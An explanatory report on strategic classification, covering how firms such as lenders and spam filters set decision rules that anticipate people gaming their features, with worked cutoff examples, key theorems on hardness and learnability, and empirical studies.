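# Strategic classification: when a firm anticipates the people it judges, and when they anticipate the firm

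## A firm that classifies people, and people who adapt

Strategic classification, a field between machine learning and game theory, studies firms that use a learned rule to decide who gets a loan or a job, and people who change the data they show the firm to get a better decision. In the standard model, the firm moves first and picks a rule that allows for how people will respond. In a smaller body of work, people move first and allow for how the firm will refit its rule to their behaviour. This report uses "firm" for what papers call the learner, institution, platform or decision-maker, and "individuals" for what they call agents or users.

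### Why a good classifier goes bad

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case (its features) and returns a label such as "accept" or "reject". Firms seldom write one by hand. A lender, for example, collects old loans whose outcomes it knows. In a process called training, a computer then searches a family of candidate rules for the one that makes the fewest or least costly mistakes on those loans. The lender applies that rule to new applicants and relies on the old patterns still holding. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, describes how machine learning is usually formulated on the assumption that no model's predictions can affect the source of the data.

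People can easily break that assumption. Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, compared families in 27 nations and found that children from homes with many books get about three more years of schooling than children from bookless homes, whatever their parents' education, occupation and class. A school that trained an admissions classifier on such data would give weight to the number of books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, the paper that gave the field its name, considered how parents would respond. Books are cheap, so parents who know that the number counts can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The school's old data was sound, but the number of books went with success at school only while parents had no reason to buy books to influence admissions.

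Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The slogan doesn't quantify the effect. How much accuracy a firm loses depends on how much people value a favorable decision and how much money or effort they need to change their features, and strategic classification models both. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the wider field, includes the example of credit applicants who alter their finances until a risk model stops working, but cautions against treating the whole field as Goodhart's law repackaged.

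Buying unread books is gaming, because it changes a feature without changing the quality the firm wants to detect. Hardt and colleagues add that gaming need not be dishonest or against any rule. A change that also raises the quality is improvement. Podimata's review of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), contrasts a student who switches schools to get a better class rank with one who studies more. The difference is whether the feature causes the quality or is only a sign of it. The standard model treats every change as gaming, which keeps the first calculations simple, but *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) says this assumption is often too restrictive.

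A person's credit score can rise without that person becoming more likely to repay. Money (2026) reported on a study of 16 years of American credit data by researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They looked at young adults whose relatives had added them to a credit card as "authorized users", which puts the card's history on the young person's own record. This raised their scores by about 30 points over those of others their age. They were then 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had started with the same score and no such help. For those who had received long histories, the gap was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Most of these relatives were presumably helping family and not trying to fool a lender, so the study is weak evidence about how much people game their scores. But anyone can use the same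 method to game a score, and some people pay a fee to join an account and "rent" its history.

### A lender with a cutoff

A small example makes the incentives exact. A lender wants to accept applicants whose true score is at least 600 and reject everyone else. It sees only the apparent score, which applicants can raise. Acceptance is worth 2 units to an applicant, and each extra point of apparent score costs 0.1 units, in money or trouble. The true score stays where it was, so all of this is gaming. (The 2 follows Hardt and colleagues, who count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1.)

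Suppose the lender trains on old files in which nobody had gamed their score, and publishes a cutoff of 600. An applicant with a true score of 610 doesn't need to do anything. One at 590 can spend 1 unit to gain 10 points and be accepted, which is worth 2 units, so she comes out 1 unit ahead. One at 570 would need 30 points at a cost of 3 units, which is more than acceptance is worth, so he doesn't try. An applicant at exactly 580 would break even. Hardt and colleagues assume that a person who is indifferent doesn't move, so that applicant is rejected and everyone above 580 is accepted. If a tenth of all applicants have true scores between 580 and 600, a rule that made no mistakes on the old files now wrongly accepts a tenth of all applicants.

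What each applicant does here is a best response, the choice that serves a party best given what the other party has done. In symbols, let *x* be a person's true features, *f* the firm's rule with values +1 and −1, and *c*(*x*, *y*) the cost of going from *x* to *y*. The person picks the *y* that makes

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

as large as possible. In the lender's case *c*(*x*, *y*) is 0.1 × (*y* − *x*) for a move upwards and zero otherwise. Write Δ(*x*) for the chosen *y*, and *h*(*x*) for the correct decision about this person. The firm then wants a rule for which *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*) as often as possible: it should reach the right verdict about the original person after that person has changed the file.

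The example assumes that every applicant knows the cutoff, faces the same cost and calculates correctly, but as Podimata notes, people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them. The lender knows the 2 and the 0.1 but not any applicant's starting score. If it knew that too, it could ignore the apparent score. Instead, it sees many applicants at exactly 600 and cannot tell from an individual file whether the applicant started there or raised their score to get there.

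### Whoever moves first has to predict

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and gives a best response. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the commitment that turns out best for the leader once the follower has responded, together with that response. To find one, the leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible move, then picks the move with the best result for itself.

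In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first and has to anticipate the follower, who sees the leader's move before responding. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, show how unequal the two tasks are. The follower solves an ordinary optimisation problem, while the leader has to solve one that contains the follower's whole problem. Even when every formula is linear, nested problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as they grow.

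In the firm-first order, the lender is the leader. It announces a cutoff before it sees any applications, applicants adjust their files, and the lender applies the cutoff it announced. It must keep to that cutoff because applicants who expected it to change once their files were in would have no reason to aim at it, and the lender would lose what game theorists call commitment power. The leader is also supposed to anticipate how applicants will adjust. A lender that published a cutoff of 600 in the belief that files would stay honest moved first but did not anticipate any adjustment.

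Hardt and colleagues point out that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping a classification rule secret, in credit scoring and elsewhere. They don't think secrecy is a robust defence, because rules leak, outsiders can infer a lot from a firm's decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure. They allow, though, that in some cases a firm may have no better option.

In the individuals-first order, applicants decide how to prepare their files, and the lender then fits its cutoff to the files it receives. An applicant who pays for ten extra points does so before the lender has set the cutoff that will apply. Knowing how the lender will respond to files like these would help the applicant, but the current cutoff is at most a clue to that response.

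| Order of play | Who commits | Who replies | Who must predict whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-first (standard model) | The firm, to a decision rule | Individuals, by changing their features | The firm must predict individuals |
| Individuals-first (reversed model) | Individuals, to a way of behaving | The firm, by fitting its rule to the resulting data | Individuals must predict the firm |

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses spam to show how both orders can arise from one situation. If a spam filter stays in place for many months, a spammer does best to write messages that get past that filter. If the email provider retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammer rewrites messages once a week, the filter running when the spammer writes hardly matters, because almost all of the week's clicks depend on the filter the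 provider trains in response. When both sides keep moving, Zrnic and colleagues therefore treat the side that updates more slowly as moving first, largely regardless of which side acted earlier.

They also cite a case from outside classification. Drivers on ride-hailing platforms have sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on. Logging off made sense only because the drivers expected the algorithm to respond this way.

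### From spam filters to loan applicants

The field began with true adversaries. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own costs and rewards. One test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter, which weighs each word as evidence for or against spam, missed 94 of the 481. A simulated spammer then added innocent-looking words to its messages. Each word cost 1 unit and each message that got through earned 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words per message without a loss. The same filter now missed all 481. A second filter, which was given the spammer's costs and used them to work out which messages might be doctored spam, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

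That recovery is striking, but the simulated spammer had prepared its messages for the ordinary filter, and the second filter had the last move. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, in the version where spammers add words, the filter's performance swung between two values and never settled. At the next retraining, the filter stopped treating the added words as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then switched to other words, and the filter came to treat the dropped words as signs of legitimate mail again.

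Brückner and Scheffer took the harder case, in which the filter commits first and the sender can study it. They trained filters on old mail and tested them on later mail, which in some collections spanned several years. On three of the four collections, filters designed to anticipate the sender's response did better than standard ones, at least in the two versions that didn't assume the worst of the sender. On the fourth, which covered only about three months, most methods performed similarly. The changes in the mail came from real senders, which makes this a better test than one with a simulated spammer. But those senders were not responding to Brückner and Scheffer's filters, so the test measures how well such a filter withstands drift in general, and only indirectly how well it withstands a sender who has studied it.

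In their introduction, Brückner and Scheffer also mention earlier work in which the sender moves first. They set that order aside because it requires the adversary to disclose its plans before the filter commits, which they thought was counterintuitive for this problem. Their objection is reasonable for a spammer facing a filter that rarely changes.

In a paper formally published in 2016, Hardt and colleagues applied the firm-first game to applicants instead of attackers. They called the players Jury and Contestant, and gave Jury an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs. A spammer's success is nearly always the email provider's failure, but both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student. So they found the early zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, a poor fit. (They counted Dalvi and colleagues' game among these, a little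 unfairly, since its two players have separate payoffs.) Firm-first then became the standard order. Zrnic and colleagues reopened the question of who moves first in 2021 with online platforms in mind, because platforms have the computing power to react to users almost at once.

The similar-sounding term "reverse causal" refers to the direction of cause between people's qualities and their features. In *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024), workers can invest in a skill, and the employer sees only a noisy test result, which workers can change only by acquiring the skill. The quality therefore changes first and the features follow, whereas in other models of improvement people change their features and the quality follows. Play still follows the standard order, in which the employer sets its hiring policy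 first and the workers, knowing the policy, decide whether the skill is worth acquiring.

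## How a firm sets a rule that allows for gaming

A lender that leaves its cutoff at 600 accepts people it meant to reject, because applicants can pay to raise their scores. If it raises the cutoff too far, it rejects good borrowers who can't afford to reach it. Hardt and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of costs, a lender can find the right cutoff with a short calculation on past applicants' files, provided it knows how much applicants must pay to change the information in their files.

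### The game in full

To the rule *f*, the cost *c*(*x*, *y*), the response Δ(*x*) and the correct decision *h*(*x*), the full model adds a population *X* of possible files and a distribution *D* that gives the frequency of each. The firm's payoff is its accuracy,

Pr[ *h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*)) ],

the share of people about whom it reaches the correct decision. The individuals' payoff is

E[ *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)) ],

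the average verdict less the average amount spent. What people spend doesn't enter the firm's payoff at all.

The firm's verdict on each person depends only on that person's file, so each person can choose what is best for themselves without considering what others do. Someone the firm would reject gets −1 by keeping their file as it is, or 1 − *c*(*x*, *y*) by changing it from *x* to an accepted file *y*. They therefore find the lowest-cost accepted file and switch to it if the cost is less than 2. The 2 only sets the units for cost. If loans became twice as valuable to applicants, every cost in the model would halve.

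It follows that the firm ends up accepting everyone who has at least one accepted file within reach, meaning at a cost below 2. The best accuracy that any published rule can attain under these conditions is the strategic maximum:

OPT = max over all rules *f* of Pr[ *h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*)) ].

This can be well below 100%, even for a firm that knows *h* and *D* perfectly. Suppose a good borrower and a bad one can reach exactly the same files for less than 2 units. The lender will then accept both or reject both, whatever rule it publishes.

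A real firm doesn't know *h* or *D*. The practical version of the game assumes that it knows the cost function and has a sample of old files, each labeled with the correct decision. Hardt and colleagues look for a method that, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a rule whose accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum.

### Why one threshold is enough

They get such a method when the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

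*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

One can read *c*₂(*y*) as the price of the file a person wants to show and *c*₁(*x*) as the value of what they already have. In the simplest case the two functions are the same, and every file has a price that doesn't depend on how its owner came by it. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. In the lender's case the price of a file is 0.1 times its score. The maximum with zero means that moving to a cheaper file is free. (There is also a technical condition, that every value of *c*₁ is a value of *c*₂ as well, so that everyone has something to show at no cost.)

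Now take any rule *f*, however intricate, and let *s* be the price of the cheapest file it accepts. A person gets in if *s* − *c*₁(*x*) is less than 2, in other words if

*c*₁(*x*) > *s* − 2.

That condition depends on *f* only through *s*, so the firm can replace *f* with the rule that accepts every file with *c*₂(*y*) ≥ *s*. It will accept the same people and so make the same mistakes.

Suppose the lender accepts apparent scores from 640 to 650 and from 700 upwards, and rejects all others. An applicant with a true score of 680 lowers her apparent score to 650 at no cost, and one with a true score of 625 pays 1.5 units to raise his to 640. Everyone with a true score above 620 is accepted, just as they would be under a plain cutoff of 640.

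With many features, the same argument determines how much weight each should get. Hardt and colleagues consider linear costs, where each unit of change in a feature costs a fixed amount. The threshold rule multiplies each feature by its cost per unit, adds up the results, and compares the total with *s*. The weights therefore depend only on what the features cost to change, while how well they predicted the outcome in the old data affects only the threshold. A feature that costs almost nothing to fake gets almost no weight, so a school using this rule would mostly ignore the bookshelves.

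Under this formula, though, applicants can change their features more easily than it seems. The formula takes the positive part of the total, so a person who gives up one valuable feature can put its full value toward another. A family could exchange a piano for books of the same value at no cost. Few people can resell what they have on such terms, and where they can't, the argument for a single threshold no longer holds.

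### From old files to a cutoff

Once the firm needs to find only one number, it can do so from old files alone. Hardt and colleagues' Algorithm 1 does this in four steps.

1. For each old file *x*ᵢ, compute *t*ᵢ = *c*₁(*x*ᵢ), the value of what that person starts with.
2. Let *s*ᵢ be the highest price between *t*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ + 2 that any file has. This is the highest bar the person could still reach. Add one more candidate, an infinite bar that nobody reaches.
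3. For each candidate bar *s*, predict that everyone with *c*₁(*x*) ≥ *s* − 2 will get in, and count how often this disagrees with the correct decisions on the old files.
4. Publish the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

The firm only needs to test these candidates, because moving the bar between two neighbouring ones doesn't change anyone's verdict in the sample. With *m* old files, it tests *m* + 1 bars.

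For the lender, 2 units buy 20 points, so each candidate cutoff lies 20 points above an old file's score. With five old files the calculation looks like this:

| True score on file | Correct decision | Candidate cutoff | Old files that would get in | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 575 | reject | 595 | all five | 2 |
| 592 | reject | 612 | 592 and above | 1 |
| 604 | accept | 624 | 604 and above | 0 |
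| 618 | accept | 638 | 618 and above | 1 |
| 650 | accept | 670 | 650 only | 2 |
| (none) | | infinite | none | 3 |

The lender publishes a cutoff of 624, which is slightly too strict because new applicants with true scores between 600 and 604 will miss out. With more old files near 600, the cutoff would approach 620. At 620, everyone with a true score above 600 can reach the cutoff for less than 2 units, and everyone below 600 would have to spend more than acceptance is worth. The applicant at 590, who spent 1 unit to pass the old cutoff, would now need 3 and doesn't try. The lender regains its original accuracy, but good borrowers between 600 and 620 now have to spend units on points they didn't need before.

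An applicant at exactly 600 would only break even by raising his score to the cutoff, so he leaves it unchanged and the lender wrongly rejects him. Hardt and colleagues avoid this case in their proof by assuming no move costs exactly 2. A lender whose scores are whole numbers can avoid it by setting the cutoff at 619.

Learning theorists know of many families of target rules that no efficient algorithm can learn, under standard assumptions, even from plenty of examples. Algorithm 1 works for all of them, which Hardt and colleagues call surprising. It can do so because it uses the correct decisions only to count mistakes at *m* + 1 possible bars, without trying to reconstruct *h*. Any finer pattern in *h* would be useless to the firm because people's responses obscure it.

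The guarantee is relative to the strategic maximum, which may be low for some targets. Suppose borrowers with even scores repay and those with odd scores don't. Without gaming, a lender could spot this and be right every time. With gaming, every published rule amounts to a cutoff, which gets about half the applicants wrong. Algorithm 1 will quickly find a rule nearly as good as the best one, but here even the best is hardly better than guessing.

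Under the formal bound, a firm needs about 1.75 million old files to come within 5 percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% confidence, though finding a cutoff on a line should take far fewer. Hardt and colleagues also prove a stronger version for data that a firm reuses. A school board might collect records to predict academic success and later want to use them to predict who will be good at basketball. If the possible targets come from a family that is learnable from a limited number of examples, one sample is enough for all of them at once.

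### What the proof needs

The proof assumes, as the lender example did, that applicants are well informed and have identical costs. It also assumes that they all value acceptance equally, that the firm knows the cost function, and that applicants were honest in the old files, which date from before anyone had a reason to game. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) single out the fixed and known cost function as a strong assumption that researchers make for mathematical convenience, and they note that what happens to these methods when it fails was poorly understood.

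The firm in this model can also only set the rule, whereas real lenders check payslips and tax authorities audit returns. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give an example in which an applicant loses 0.6 units by earning a credential or 0.2 by misreporting her assets, plus another 2 if she is caught misreporting. If the firm catches 5% of false reports, her expected loss from lying is 0.3, so she lies. If it catches 40%, her expected loss is 1.0, so she earns the credential. A firm that can audit may therefore keep a useful feature that it would ignore under the standard model.

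Assuming separability keeps the computation easy, but the assumption can be relaxed somewhat. Applicants may have several routes to a better file, each with its own separable cost, and take the one with the lowest cost. For this case Hardt and colleagues give a second algorithm that sets one threshold per route and accepts only files that clear them all. With 1,000 old files, it has to try about a million combinations of thresholds for two routes and about a billion for three. Any cost function on a finite population can be broken down into such routes, but the number of routes may be as large as the square of the population size.

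They proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general costs. This holds even if the cost behaves like a distance, meaning it is the same in both directions and a detour never saves money, and even if the firm already knows the correct decision on every file.

The proof converts a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a population of applicants. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. In the population that Hardt and colleagues construct, every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5 units, and only the moves that cost 1.5 are worth making. The firm can accept qualified people only by accepting files that certain unqualified people can also reach. It does better than rejecting everybody only if it can choose files that the same unqualified people can reach, with as much overlap as possible.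 Such a choice exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for setting rules could also be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

The theorem concerns a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows. It leaves open whether a firm could quickly find a rule within a fixed margin, say one percentage point, of the strategic maximum.

A firm might also settle for a rule that is only locally best. It could start with any rule, flip the decision on one file at a time, keep the flips that raise accuracy, and stop when no single flip helps. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that finding even a locally best rule is PLS-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large group of local-search problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. This result also holds for distance-like costs and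 a known target. They did not settle how hard it is to find a stable point in Hardt and colleagues' game, which is a rule that would stay the same if the firm retrained it on the behaviour it causes, but they suspect that this may be easier.

Both hardness results are about the worst case, and their proofs use contrived populations. Unless some long-standing conjectures are false, no method is fast on every cost function, but the problem may be much easier for a particular lender's costs.

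### An early test on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people recommend and review places. The data contained 7,076 short reviews, or "tips", half of which were labelled as spam. They used 15 of the 60 recorded features, the ones that earlier work had found most informative. Spammers want their tips to be classified as "not spam".

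The cost represented the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a tip. Removing a web link or a phone number defeats the purpose of the spam, so the researchers gave it a coefficient of 1 per standard deviation, the same as for gaining followers. Adding words or capital letters is easy, so its coefficient was 0.1. The researchers did not claim that the costs were realistic, and they described the exact values as rather arbitrary.

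The assumed cost function was partly guesswork, so the experiments tested what happens when it is wrong. Simulated spammers responded to a true cost function that differed from the one the algorithm used. The two gave the features different relative weights, and in one set of tests the angle between the weight vectors was about 23 degrees. The true cost function also contained a squared-distance term that no separable cost function can reproduce. The amount of gaming varied too, measured by how many standard deviations a spammer was willing to move.

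Hardt and colleagues compared Algorithm 1 with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that had done well on this data but makes no allowance for gaming. The standard classifier's accuracy dropped sharply with even small amounts of gaming. Algorithm 1 was more accurate as soon as there was a little gaming, despite the errors in the cost function. Hardt and colleagues plotted these accuracies but didn't give the numbers. They also tried a hybrid that treated the standard classifier's score as one more feature that is hard to fake, and it was more accurate than either method alone over a good range of settings.

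The tips and labels were real, but the same people simulated the gaming and wrote the cost function. The support vector machine was also easy to beat because it was never retrained. So the test supports a fairly modest claim: a rule that allows for gaming beats one that doesn't when people's gaming at least loosely matches what the firm expects. The test doesn't show whether actual spammers on Apontador would have behaved like the simulated ones.

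### Training on anticipated responses

According to Levanon and Rosenfeld, algorithms for strategic classification were still not widely used by 2021, mainly because most of the work had been theoretical. They proposed building people's responses to the rule into ordinary training. For each old file, the computer works out how that person would change it under the current draft of the rule, checks how the draft classifies the changed file, and adjusts the draft to reduce its mistakes.

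Training such a rule is difficult because applicants' best responses can change abruptly. If a lender lowers its cutoff by a single point, an applicant may go from not moving to moving 19 points. Standard training methods rely on measuring how a small adjustment changes the result, which they can't do at a jump. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the sharp step between rejection and acceptance with a smooth curve, so that the predicted response changes gradually. With the same setup, a firm that is uncertain about applicants' costs can list the ones it considers plausible and train the rule to do well against the worst of them.

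Most practical methods still handle only linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. When the rule is linear and the cost is squared distance, a formula gives everyone's exact best response. Computing best responses is intractable in general for the curved boundaries that neural networks produce. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) approximates them by searching for the lowest-cost change that crosses the boundary, subject to a cost below 2. The search is guaranteed to find the true best response only when it can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the global one.

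Nobody can observe the true best response to a curved rule, so Geary and colleagues compare approximations by counting how often each finds a move that is worth making and gets the person accepted. Whenever a method finds such a move, the true best response would also get that person accepted. So if two methods never report a false success, the one that finds more successes approximates the true response more closely. They report that rules trained with their method were more accurate under gaming on common datasets.

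### How many examples a firm needs

Learning theorists measure the complexity of a family of rules by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Cutoffs on a credit score have VC dimension 1, because a cutoff can be set to accept or reject any single applicant, but no cutoff accepts the lower-scoring of two applicants and rejects the higher. A family is learnable from a limited number of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

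Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, adapted this measure to gaming. Their strategic VC dimension counts the patterns of verdicts that a family can produce after people have responded. If it equals *d*, a firm can get within ε of the best rule in the family, with probability 1 − δ, using a number of examples proportional to

(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε².

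People can also want different decisions from the same rule. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people who could work from home wanted a test, while some low earners without paid leave preferred to avoid one because they feared losing income. When a rule decides who gets tested, some people will therefore game it to get a test and others to avoid one.

Under separable costs, the strategic VC dimension of any family of rules is at most 2, as long as nobody is indifferent to the outcome. It is 1 if everyone wants acceptance equally, as in Hardt and colleagues' model. This restates the single-threshold argument, because gaming reduces every rule to a cutoff.

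For linear rules on *d* features, Sundaram and colleagues found that gaming does not make learning statistically harder if everyone faces the same distance-like cost, because the strategic VC dimension is *d* + 1, the same as the ordinary one. If costs may differ from person to person without restriction, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite even with two features, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone has the same costs.

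How hard it is to compute a rule depends on how the desire for acceptance varies between people. Suppose some linear rule would judge everyone correctly after gaming, and everyone faces the same distance-like cost of gaming. The firm can then quickly find a rule that fits its old files if every unqualified person wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified person does, which includes the standard case where everyone wants it equally. When preferences are arbitrary, finding such a rule is NP-hard.

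A simple family of rules can become unlearnable even when the possible moves are simple. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*. They built a family of rules on a single numerical feature, with VC dimension 1, that becomes unlearnable once everyone can move a fixed distance up or down.

A small version of the construction has eight rules, one for each subset of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The decimals of the values a rule accepts encode its subset. The rule for {1, 3} has the code 0.101 and accepts only 1.101 and 3.101. The rule for {2} has the code 0.010 and accepts only 2.010. No two rules accept the same value, so a single accepted example identifies the rule, and learning is easy.

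Three people are at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and each can now move by up to a third. Under the rule for {1, 3}, the first can reach an accepted point at 1.101 and the third can reach one at 3.101, but the second has none in range, so the firm accepts only the first and third. Under the rule for {2}, it accepts only the second. The eight rules produce all eight patterns of verdicts, so the dimension has risen from 1 to 3. The same construction works for any number of people, and Filmus and colleagues combine the versions into one family whose dimension after gaming is infinite, however short the distance people can move.

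This doesn't contradict the bound of 2 under separable costs. Under those costs, people can move down for free, so the person at 2⅓ could drop to 1.101 and get in, and the pattern would reduce to a cutoff. The family is unlearnable because people can move only a limited distance in either direction.

This failure of learnability also requires rules that encode information in their decimal digits, which no lender would use. Filmus and colleagues show that rules remain learnable if one fixed formula describes the rules and another describes the possible moves, and both use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. That covers linear rules, decision trees, the usual kinds of neural networks and most common distance measures. The number of examples needed then depends mainly on how many adjustable parameters the rule has. These results assume that gaming doesn't change people's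 true quality. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes a proof that a finite strategic VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability when people truly improve.

### Learning one applicant at a time

Many firms don't have a stock of honest files. They meet applicants one after another, see only the files that people choose to show, and adjust the rule as they go. The usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes the firm makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, reduced the regret under gaming to the rate that is standard without gaming. For a million applicants and a thousand candidate rules, and leaving out constant factors, the best earlier guarantee was about 67,000 extra mistakes, and theirs is about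 2,600.

Hutton and colleagues get this result by making better use of the rounds in which the firm sees an honest file. When the firm accepts everyone, nobody has a reason to change their file, and earlier work relied on doing this at random moments. Hutton and colleagues noticed that rejected files are honest too, because a person who could have reached an accepted file would have done so. If the firm knows which changes people can make, it can use an honest file to work out how each of its candidate rules would have fared. In the same example, it would need to accept everyone only about once in 380 rounds.

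However, Hutton and colleagues prove that a firm limited to its own candidate rules, without the option to accept everyone, can't match this rate unless it has far more applicants than rules.

The method has the firm draw a rule at random for each applicant and announce it before the applicant responds. Hiding the draw would be worse, because applicants would then respond to the odds of each rule, and the firm's regret could grow in direct proportion to the number of applicants. In some cases, even when one of the candidate rules would make no mistakes, every method, randomised or not, eventually makes a number of mistakes proportional to the number of files a person can reach.

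Like the standard model, these guarantees assume that the firm knows every move an applicant could make. They also assume that it later learns the correct decision on each applicant, including those it turned down. An email provider can check its spam folder for messages it blocked by mistake, but a lender never finds out whether someone it rejected would have repaid.

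## People who are ill-informed, inconsistent, or truly improve

A lender that publishes a cutoff of 620 gets every decision right only if its applicants know the cutoff, work out exactly how much to raise their scores, and raise them in ways that don't improve their ability to repay. The standard model makes all three assumptions. Researchers have relaxed each one, and the lender's best policy changes each time.

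### Keeping the rule secret

Many lenders keep their scoring rules secret, and applicants try to work them out anyway. In Germany, a campaign collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that trains a rule *f* that accounts for gaming, as Hardt and colleagues recommend, but doesn't publish it. Each applicant sees some other people's files and the firm's decisions on them, estimates the rule, and changes their own file to satisfy the estimate.

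As before, Δ(*x*) is a person's response to the real rule. Write Δ̂(*x*) for their response to the estimate. The price of opacity is the increase in the firm's error rate that secrecy causes:

Pr[ *h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(Δ̂(*x*)) ] − Pr[ *h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(Δ(*x*)) ].

A small error in applicants' estimate of a secret cutoff can cause the lender to make many more mistakes. Suppose the cutoff is 620 and applicants believe it is 619. Everyone with a true score between 600 and 619 stops at 619, and the lender rejects them all. If a tenth of applicants are in that range, a one-point misunderstanding makes the lender get a tenth of its decisions wrong. Few applicants would score 619 without gaming, but gaming puts many of them there, just below the real cutoff. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants believe the cutoff is 621, the lender loses only those with true scores just above 600, who think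 raising their scores that far is not quite worth it.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy changes verdicts only by causing the firm to reject some people it would have accepted under a public rule. This hurts the firm if it would have been right to accept most of them. Suppose the firm would misjudge 3% of applicants under a public rule. Then at most 3% of applicants are people it would have accepted by mistake. If the firm now rejects more than 6% of all applicants because of secrecy, most of those rejections are mistakes, so its error rate must rise. In general, secrecy is sure to hurt the firm when it changes the verdict on more than twice as many people as the firm would misjudge under a public rule. Below that level it may hurt or help, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases where it helped.

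They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and treated the platform's risk scores as the correct decisions. Secrecy reduced the firm's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had only a few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points when they had 4,096 examples each. When examples were scarce, the firm's secrecy led it to reject about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a public rule, and people with few social connections were especially disadvantaged. One simulated applicant would have been accepted with her original file, but she changed it because the firm had rejected nearly everyone she could observe, and she was rejected because of the change.

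*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that the price of opacity can be positive. Their comparison is somewhat biased against secrecy because their secretive firm assumes that applicants know the rule it has hidden from them. They also consider a firm that knows how applicants will misread its rule. That firm can account for those misreadings in training, with learning guarantees like those for a public rule. So the damage comes from the firm's inability to predict what applicants will believe.

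### People who miss the mark

Publishing the rule doesn't fully solve this, because people also respond inexactly to rules they can see. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that exact best responses are a poor basis for the whole theory. In the standard model, an applicant either raises their apparent score exactly to the cutoff or leaves it unchanged. The model therefore predicts a spike in apparent scores at the cutoff and a gap just below it.

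They looked for such spikes in earlier empirical work. In 2003, many American lenders used a score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, but the distribution of credit scores from that year looks continuous. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but there is no significant jump at the rounding points. New York's high school exit exams did have jumps at the pass marks, because teachers raised some pupils' scores to the pass mark while grading. Those jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

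The credit data are weak evidence because lenders use different cutoffs and look at more than the score, and because the curve would also be smooth if hardly anyone gamed the score. A field experiment in Kenya provides stronger evidence. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that paid participants if it classified them as having a high income. Participants who saw the app's exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see it often changed theirs in the wrong direction.

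The model has the same problem when costs differ between people, because costs affect only whether someone moves, and everyone who moves aims for the cutoff. If people respond approximately, some overshoot the cutoff but nobody stops short of it, so the empty stretch below it remains.

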